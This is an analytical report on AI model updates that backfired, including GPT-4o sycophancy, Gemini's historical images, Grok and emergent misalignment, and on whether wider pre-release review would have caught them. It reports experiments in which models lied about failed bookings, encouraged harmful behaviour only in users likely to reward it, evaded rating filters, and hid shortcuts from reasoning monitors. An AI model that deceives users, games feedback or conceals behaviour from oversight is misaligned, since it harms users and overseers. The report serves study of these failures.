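The closest experiment to the GPT-4o update took place in Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted love, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

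Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high one. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness scores fell, especially with the high weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The paper's introduction mentions gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with these results, since the 28% gain came from the version that lost the most helpfulness.

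When the model was optimized too strongly for the reward, it began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used the heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so the model had probably learned that saying goodbye earns hearts. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. The researchers tried filtering out the examples that taught this, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

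This setup shares the main features of OpenAI's account: real users, a commercial chatbot and a new approval signal added to existing rewards. It shows that even a signal with a fairly small weight can change a chatbot's tone and weaken other goals. But a bubbly tone differs from praise for a bad business plan, and a helpfulness score does not distinguish between them. The experiment also illustrates why the signal attracts companies. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and thumbs-up ratings had a similar but weaker correlation with later activity. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

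OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had contributed to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited inappropriate agreement. The profile increased such agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the additional text was not the cause. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

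OpenAI had the impression that memory worsened sycophancy only in some cases, which is believable given the large differences between models and the weaker effect at a distance. But neither Meta experiment combined an approval reward with memory, so neither tests OpenAI's suggestion that its changes did more harm together than separately.

Training a model on user approval can make it harmful or deceptive as well as cheerful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug use, and rated the model highly when it encouraged them. In another, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and users gave the model worse ratings if it admitted the error.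 The model behaved well almost everywhere at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged the drug use and lied that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement and the rest would rate it badly. The model learned to recognize the 2% from background information about them and encouraged only those users. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. So an ordinary release test for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025, could still miss flattery aimed at a small group.

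These experiments are much less realistic than Meta's. Another language model played the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the rules for what users would reward. The results show that a model can find and exploit a flaw in its ratings, but not how often real ratings have such flaws. The same limitation applies to *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media simulation, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The 188.6% is a relative increase, so the final rate could still have been low.

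### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

Researchers could not test Gemini's images of people before Google paused the feature, but they could test the suspected mechanism on other image generators. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Wan, Wu and colleagues compiled 756 groups of people in historical events. Of these, 600 concerned race and the rest gender. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to work out who had been present in each group. Two people checked a sample of its answers and judged about 93% correct.

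The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added instruction about diversity. One such instruction was simply to show people "from diverse racial groups". A program then sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers compared the categories in each picture with the historical answer. They also tried adding historical facts that a language model had extracted from Wikipedia. The results for DALL-E 3 on race were:

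| Added to the request | Categories correctly present or absent | Extra categories per picture, compared with history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diversity instruction, with "think step by step" | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| Diversity instruction, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of categories. A second, differently worded diversity instruction reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the instruction.

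This result directly demonstrates the error in Gemini's pictures of soldiers and the Founding Fathers, where a general instruction about diversity makes pictures of particular historical groups less accurate. The measured loss of accuracy is smaller than the viral pictures might suggest, partly because the experiment's pictures were already inaccurate without the instruction. DALL-E 3's own prompt rewriting may also have added some diversity to the unmodified requests. The program that classified the faces also makes mistakes, which would lower every score.

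On average, "think step by step" recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on race with this diversity instruction and most of it with the other, which is more encouraging than Wan and colleagues suggest. They call the method a failure because a language model, asked to reason before writing the image prompt, sometimes wrote that only men had taken part in an event and then planned to add women anyway. The recovered accuracy supports the idea that the language model in Gemini's pipeline already had much of the historical knowledge it needed but was not applying it.

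Adding facts from Wikipedia worked better still, but the comparison favors this method because the researchers created the correct answers by searching Wikipedia in the same way. The test set also contains only historical requests. A system that added historical facts could score well on it and still draw every dog walker as white, so the experiment does not show that the method would preserve diversity where Google wanted it.

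### One bad habit that spreads

The side effects in the warmth and approval experiments are fairly easy to connect to the training. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much stranger case when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

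In the original work, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate educational purpose, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A common interpretation is that a malicious assistant would secretly give someone dangerous code, so training on that behavior strengthens the whole malicious character, while training on code written for a security class does not. Later work cited in *Follow the Gradient* fits this interpretation. Different kinds of harmful training led to a similar internal pattern, and a broadly harmful model was a more stable result of the training than one that misbehaved only on the narrow task.

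The effect is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports replicating it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 points and lowered scores on a general alignment test by 13.4 points. The same kind of training had much less consistent effects on open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. For some models, the result was significant in one training run but not in a second. Another study cited in the paper found no emergent misalignment in one Qwen model. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, which is worrying for companies because their released models have usually had a lot of alignment training.

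How widely the effects of training spread also seems to depend partly on the form of the training examples, not just on whether they are harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares training sets that include insecure code, bad medical advice and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Bad advice had similar effects whether it was about medicine, sports or finance, but insecure code generally had different ones. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained to mention goblins, the habit could also stay almost entirely within one persona or spread widely, depending on how the researchers had introduced it.

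xAI attributed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to old instructions in the prompt, though some observers blamed fine-tuning. The emergent misalignment experiments instead change a model's weights, so if xAI's account is right, emergent misalignment did not trigger the replies. At most, it had already made the model easier to push into hate speech, and nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok's earlier training included anything like the data in these experiments.

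### Corrections that hid the behavior

Some experiments also showed that a repair could remove the obvious form of a behavior but leave a subtler one. Williams and colleagues tried to stop their booking assistant from lying by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter missed these conversations because a remark about the weather looks harmless.

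Adding ordinary safety examples to the training worked even less well. In the setting where users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, the model remained almost as harmful even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on the standard tests improved, however, so anyone relying on them would have underestimated the problem. Filtering reduced harm in several other settings, so the researchers conclude that such repairs can work but are unreliable.

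Google described an accidental example from its own training in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Emergent misalignment can also persist after a fix. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that researchers first trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After the second round of training, misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. They returned in substantial numbers on two of the eight questions when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training. The researchers found a similar result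 with an open model from DeepSeek.

This experiment is closer to what happened with Grok than the original insecure-code experiment, because a prompt triggers the behavior. A hidden flaw of this kind could explain why only Grok's public version reportedly praised Hitler, but bad enough instructions could also have made a model without such a flaw do so. xAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same instructions and hateful threads to several models, including earlier versions of Grok. If only the July version praised Hitler, something in its training was probably at fault.

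## Would a review of the whole system have caught these failures?

The experiments show that a narrow change can alter a model's behavior far from its target. Many people conclude from this and from the public failures that companies should test the whole product before they release a fix. Some of the companies involved have disclosed much more than others about the checks they ran.

| Case | What changed | Checks passed | Warning missed | Time to detection | Remedy |
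|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | Tuning to show a range of people | Not disclosed | Staff reportedly warned of "overdiversification" | Three weeks | Images of people switched off for six months |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward from user ratings, with memory and data changes | Offline evaluations, A/B tests | Testers' doubts about tone | Two days after full release | Prompt edit, then rollback |
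| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions returned by accident | Not disclosed | Partisan replies in the preceding days | By the next morning | Bot disabled, instructions deleted |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Reward for a "Nerdy" personality | Not disclosed | 175% rise in "goblin" | About four months from first sign to first clue | Reward removed, data filtered, prompt instruction |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | More training on distress | Mental health and self-harm tests | None known | Unclear | Less cautious model after 12 weeks |
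| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Word limits in the prompt | Several weeks of evaluations | None known | Four days | Line withdrawn |
| ChatGPT's use of names, late 2026 | Request to use names less | Not disclosed | None known | Within about two weeks | Names restored |

*ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the newest of these cases. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT started nearly every response with their name, and OpenAI asked the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, other users reported that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. One had not seen theirs in six conversations. In early December, Justin Bleuel of OpenAI announced a fix and admitted that the company had "overcorrected". The failure is trivial, but it is an unusually clear example of a failed fix because OpenAI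 itself connected the original complaint, the change and the new complaint.

### The argument and its premises

The usual argument for wider review has three premises:

1. The company judged each change by whether it fixed its own target.
2. The harm appeared in other uses of the product, or only when several changes came together.
3. Wider testing before release would have revealed the harm.

The conclusion is that narrow fixes need a system-level review, a test of the whole product before release, with all changes combined and across its real range of uses. The argument also depends on the assumption that the company would have acted on what it found. People rarely state this assumption, and in several of the cases it is the one in doubt.

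Companies often tested more than the behavior they meant to change. Anthropic spent weeks running coding evaluations on an instruction meant only to make Claude Code less wordy. When it lowered the default effort, it measured the loss of intelligence as well as the gain in speed. OpenAI tested the parts of the GPT-4o update separately and then together. The goblin case better fits the premise that companies checked only the intended change, since a reward for nerdy answers presumably couldn't measure changes in the answers other users got.

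Gemini's soldiers and ChatGPT's goblins appeared outside the settings the companies had in mind, but the harm with names was in the behavior OpenAI had set out to change. A test that only checked whether ChatGPT used names less often would have passed a model that never used them. OpenAI needed to test name use against a lower limit as well as an upper one, which would not have required a review of the whole product.

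Harmful combinations of changes are less well documented than the coverage suggests. Anthropic said its three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like one broad decline. The only harmful combination it described was between the length limit and other changes to the prompt. Tessl's *Anthropic postmortem shows how small changes compounded into Claude Code failure* (2026) instead describes the three changes as interacting in unexpected ways. Tessl sells tools for testing such changes, so it has an interest in the lesson it draws. For GPT-4o, OpenAI tentatively blamed a combination of changes, while the New York Times investigation blamed the weight given to user approval.

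### Counting the combinations

Even so, testing changes one at a time is not enough, because it can't reveal a fault that needs two or more of them at once. An update with ten changes has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, minus the one with no changes and the ten with only one). If the changes are in training, each combination needs its own training run.

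Users will receive only one of those 1,013 combinations, the version with all ten changes, so the company can test that release candidate directly. The other combinations matter mostly when the candidate fails and staff want to know why. Staff can then test ten more versions, each with one change removed, and see when the fault disappears. This doesn't work if two changes can each cause the fault alone, because removing only one of them leaves the fault in place. Staff then have to remove changes in groups.

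Making sure that the candidate matches what users will get is harder. In April 2026, Claude Code had three affected models. With two effort levels, and sessions that had or had not sat idle, that made 12 configurations, not counting differences in what users were working on. Anthropic's staff also often used a different build from the public one.

If xAI's account is right, software could have caught Grok's July failure without testing the model's behavior, by comparing the text the model was about to receive with the instructions xAI had approved. The comparison would have revealed the old lines before Grok answered anyone.

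### Would wider tests have found the harm?

A review of the whole system would almost certainly have caught Gemini's failure, because a handful of historical prompts would have been enough to reveal it. It is less clear that a review would have caught GPT-4o's. OpenAI tested the combined model, but it passed because no release test measured sycophancy. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, agrees that OpenAI should have had a sycophancy test but asks what it would have shown.

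A review of the whole system might have shown less than people assume. Companies usually compare a candidate with the version already in use, and that version, GG, was reportedly sycophantic too, so the candidate could have looked only modestly more sycophantic. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for either version in its post-mortem, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. But users noticed the sycophancy within hours, which suggests that a reasonable test would have detected something.

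Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, had a more basic objection. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe called any use of thumbs-up data in training risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. On this view, OpenAI should have left the signal out instead of relying on tests to catch its side effects. That would have been safer in April 2025, but OpenAI would have lost a signal that often identifies bad answers.

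Anthropic provides the best direct evidence that a wider check can work. It found the harm from the length limit by running a broader set of evaluations after a narrower set had missed it. It also had its automated reviewer re-examine the code changes that introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

That second result is encouraging, but it was obtained in hindsight, using Opus 4.7, which came out three weeks after the bug shipped. Anthropic also did not report how often the reviewer flagged harmless code, which matters because a reviewer that flagged everything would also have caught this bug.

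Testing more widely produces more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 50 independent evaluations on a harmless change, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Staff will release very little if they investigate every drop, but a habit of ignoring drops will eventually lead them to ignore a real one. The sensible response is to repeat the failed evaluation on fresh examples or another model. Anthropic's 3% drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

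### Warnings that did not change the decision

More evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and Google's team had reportedly heard about overdiversification. OpenAI had counted the goblins in November and decided they weren't alarming, and Anthropic knew that medium effort made Claude slightly worse. In these cases, a better launch decision might have prevented the failure without any new tests.

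OpenAI also had some reason to distrust one number that favored the GPT-4o update, how often users came back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in the fall of 2024 the company and a team at MIT analyzed surveys of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but it was a good reason not to treat frequent visits by themselves as a sign of success a few months later.

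The pressure to increase use continued after the rollback. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The people deciding on launches therefore had a target that a more agreeable chatbot could help them meet. The warmer GPT-5.1 came out in November. Its regressions were small, so these events are not evidence that OpenAI knowingly traded away safety.

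### Owners, weak models and disagreement among users

Some failures may follow from what an owner wants. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta compares Grok's fixation on South Africa with Gemini's pictures and argues that both systems reflected their creators' choices. That argument explains some of Grok's political answers better than it explains Gemini's pictures of soldiers. After Musk complained about Grok's answer on political violence, xAI changed the prompt and Grok began to blame the left. A review inside xAI might have approved the new answer, because reviewers judge a product against the company's goals. Only a test of factual accuracy, or a reviewer with some independence from Musk, would have been likely to catch the problem.

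A weak underlying model may partly explain Grok's praise of Hitler, since a sounder model should not need much protection from three lines about tone. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports a broader claim by Brin, Google's cofounder, that any text model will say some "pretty weird things" if people test it deeply. He also said Google was still not sure why its own model leaned left. If he is right about text models, this complicates his view that Gemini failed for lack of thorough testing, because a thorough test will always find something and the company still has to decide which faults are bad enough to stop a release.

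In other cases, users want incompatible things. Some disliked hearing their name in every reply, and others were hurt when it disappeared. OpenAI conceded in its first post about GPT-4o that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Brin said much the same about politics, where people disagree about what counts as misinformation. A review can reveal who will be unhappy with a change, but the company still has to make the choice.

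The obvious solution is to let users choose, and OpenAI now offers several personalities. However, each one is another configuration to test, and the goblins came from one of them.

The cases support a weaker conclusion than the one usually drawn. Missing measurements explain the Gemini, GPT-4o and length-limit failures reasonably well, but overruled warnings explain about as much. A system-level review would have helped most where the company wanted a good result but had not checked the right things.

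### How often fixes fail

All of these cases are failures that became public. Fixes that work rarely get news coverage. NPR, for example, mentions only in passing that Gemini had refused to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, and that Google appeared to have corrected the answer within days. There must be many such corrections. Failures that few people noticed are also missing, particularly those that made a model slightly worse without making it say anything obviously strange.

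Software companies' standard measure of how often changes cause problems is the change failure rate, which Datadog's *Change Failure Detection* defines as the number of deployments that cause problems and need a remedy, divided by the total number of deployments. Outsiders know about some of the behavior fixes that caused problems, but almost nothing about how many fixes were deployed in total.

The second number is probably large. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists 131 versions, nearly one a day, from the withdrawal of the length limit on April 20, 2026, to September 18, not counting the version that withdrew it. Most of the entries concern features and ordinary bugs, so dividing the number of public failures by 131 would not give a failure rate for behavior fixes. But the list gives some idea of how many changes a product goes through between the ones that make the news.

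Google's reliability engineers estimate, according to Datadog, that deployments cause about 70% of incidents. This figure doesn't measure how often deployments fail. If a company makes 1,000 deployments and has ten incidents, seven of them caused by deployments, 0.7% of its deployments failed.

The other figure comes from a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarizes the results. The three-in-four figure counts companies that have rolled back an agent at least once, so it can be high even when rollbacks are rare. If a company makes 100 changes and each has a 1% chance of ending in a rollback, the chance of at least one rollback is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

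The same survey found a higher rollback rate, 81%, among organizations with the most mature governance. Sinch's chief product officer attributed this to better monitoring. That is plausible, but these organizations may also run more agents and so have more to roll back. A low rollback rate can mean that a company makes good changes or that it doesn't notice bad ones.

To learn whether system-level review prevents failures, someone would need to compare the failure rates of similar changes made with and without it. The companies could do this with their own records. The public cases can't answer the question because there is no matching public list of reviewed changes that went well.

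### What the companies promised

Google promised "extensive testing" before Gemini drew people again, and Sundar Pichai also promised improved launch processes, stronger evaluations and red-teaming. Within about two weeks of the pause, Brin said Gemini should be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". That figure applied only to cases Google had tested. Improving on prompts that have already gone viral is fairly easy, and it is weak evidence of how the system will handle prompts nobody has tried. Google evidently wasn't satisfied either, since it kept the feature off for months afterward. This is the clearest example of a company letting a behavior problem delay a release.

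OpenAI made the broadest promises. In May 2025 it said it would formally consider personality, deception and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and publish known limitations even with small updates.

OpenAI clearly did some of this. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, and later system cards reported emotional reliance and mental health scores, including unflattering ones. The alpha phase is hard to check because OpenAI promised it only "in some cases". The promise about blocking launches is even harder to check because the public rarely hears about a release that a company stopped.

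GPT-5.3 Instant is the most interesting test case. Its self-harm scores had fallen in OpenAI's offline tests, but OpenAI released it because it had not seen more bad responses among real users. In April 2025, OpenAI had also given more weight to evidence from users than to a warning from inside the company. The later decision is easier to defend because OpenAI was checking for the harm itself rather than users' approval. It would be easier still to defend if OpenAI had published the size of its online test, which it did not.

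None of the promises prevented the later overcorrections. GPT-5.2 Instant annoyed people by trying to soothe them, and the instruction about names went too far a year and a half after OpenAI wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An opt-in trial might have caught both problems if the volunteers had included people who liked the existing behavior as well as people who had complained about it.

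Anthropic's promises were the most specific. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep using ablations to learn what each line does. It also said instructions written for one model would apply only to that model, which would have kept the length limit from applying to Opus 4.6. It promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less intelligent, and said more staff would use the exact public build.

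These measures match the faults Anthropic found, but line-by-line ablation can miss two harmful lines if each hides the effect of removing the other. It works best alongside a test of the whole prompt.

The product has since become harder for any person to review as a whole. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that by July a version of Claude that works through Slack was landing 65% of the team's product engineering changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the code was roughly 90% by October and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

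A system-level review now has to consist mostly of automated tests and AI reviewers. This need not lower quality, since a newer model found the caching bug that several human reviewers missed. But somebody has to decide what the tests and AI reviewers should look for. An outsider can't tell from a list of versions whether Anthropic has run the promised evaluations on each prompt change.

### What published prompts can reveal

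A published prompt would have let users quickly check the complaint about names. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid names unless they asked, but chatbots often invent such explanations, so users had to wait for Bleuel to confirm that OpenAI had asked for fewer names.

A single line of a prompt can be informative. When Codex's prompt turned out to ban mentions of goblins, the business professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies keep these prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reproduces his post, from the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Mollick was right about the habit, but he could not have learned from the line that it came from a reward for a different product's personality.

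This limit applies to most of the cases. Outsiders can't learn from a prompt about the rewards that made GPT-4o flatter people or the training that made GPT-5.2 Instant too soothing. If the account from people close to Gemini is right, much of its diversity rule was in the weights of a rewriting model. xAI had published a prompt for Grok, but other code added lines that were not in it. Outsiders would need the full text that the model receives after all the software has assembled it.

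Besides publishing prompts, DiResta wanted companies to keep dated versions, disclose when they had manually adjusted a model after a news story or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails for outputs. Disclosing manual adjustments would cover changes in training, where published prompts are least useful. She also worried that xAI's decision to publish its prompts might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

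Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. Nine months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had counted xAI as well, so either xAI's practice had changed or Willison did not think it qualified. Companies publish these prompts voluntarily and can stop at any time.

### When a quick patch is the right choice

A full review takes time, and sometimes users are already being hurt. OpenAI was right to edit GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, before anyone knew what had gone wrong in training. The edit was crude, but it reached users sooner than a rollback could have.

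*Model Rollback Velocity* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains why rollbacks are slow. The servers still running the old model may not have room for all the traffic, so the company has to move users back in stages. The old model's cache of processed text is also out of date, which makes its first requests slower and more expensive. A company can prepare by keeping spare capacity and a second cache, but it has to pay for them before anything goes wrong.

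In such a situation, the fair comparison is between a patch that might have side effects and a fault that is certainly doing harm. A narrow patch that lasts one day can't do much damage, and the rollback will remove it anyway. The case for patching is weaker when the company can turn the product off. Nobody depended on @grok for anything urgent, and xAI should have disabled it while looking for the cause. After the emergency had passed, xAI patched too hastily, and its next prompt updates swung Grok's political answers to the left and then back to the right within days.

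GPT-5.5's goblin instruction was a reasonable patch for a different reason. Retraining would have delayed the whole model to fix a quirk that did little harm, and users could remove the instruction themselves.

The bigger danger is that a temporary patch becomes permanent. A company can reduce this risk by giving every emergency change an owner and an expiry date, and by putting any it wants to keep through normal review. Google's block on labeling gorillas in its photo app was a reasonable immediate response in 2015, but it was still in place years later.
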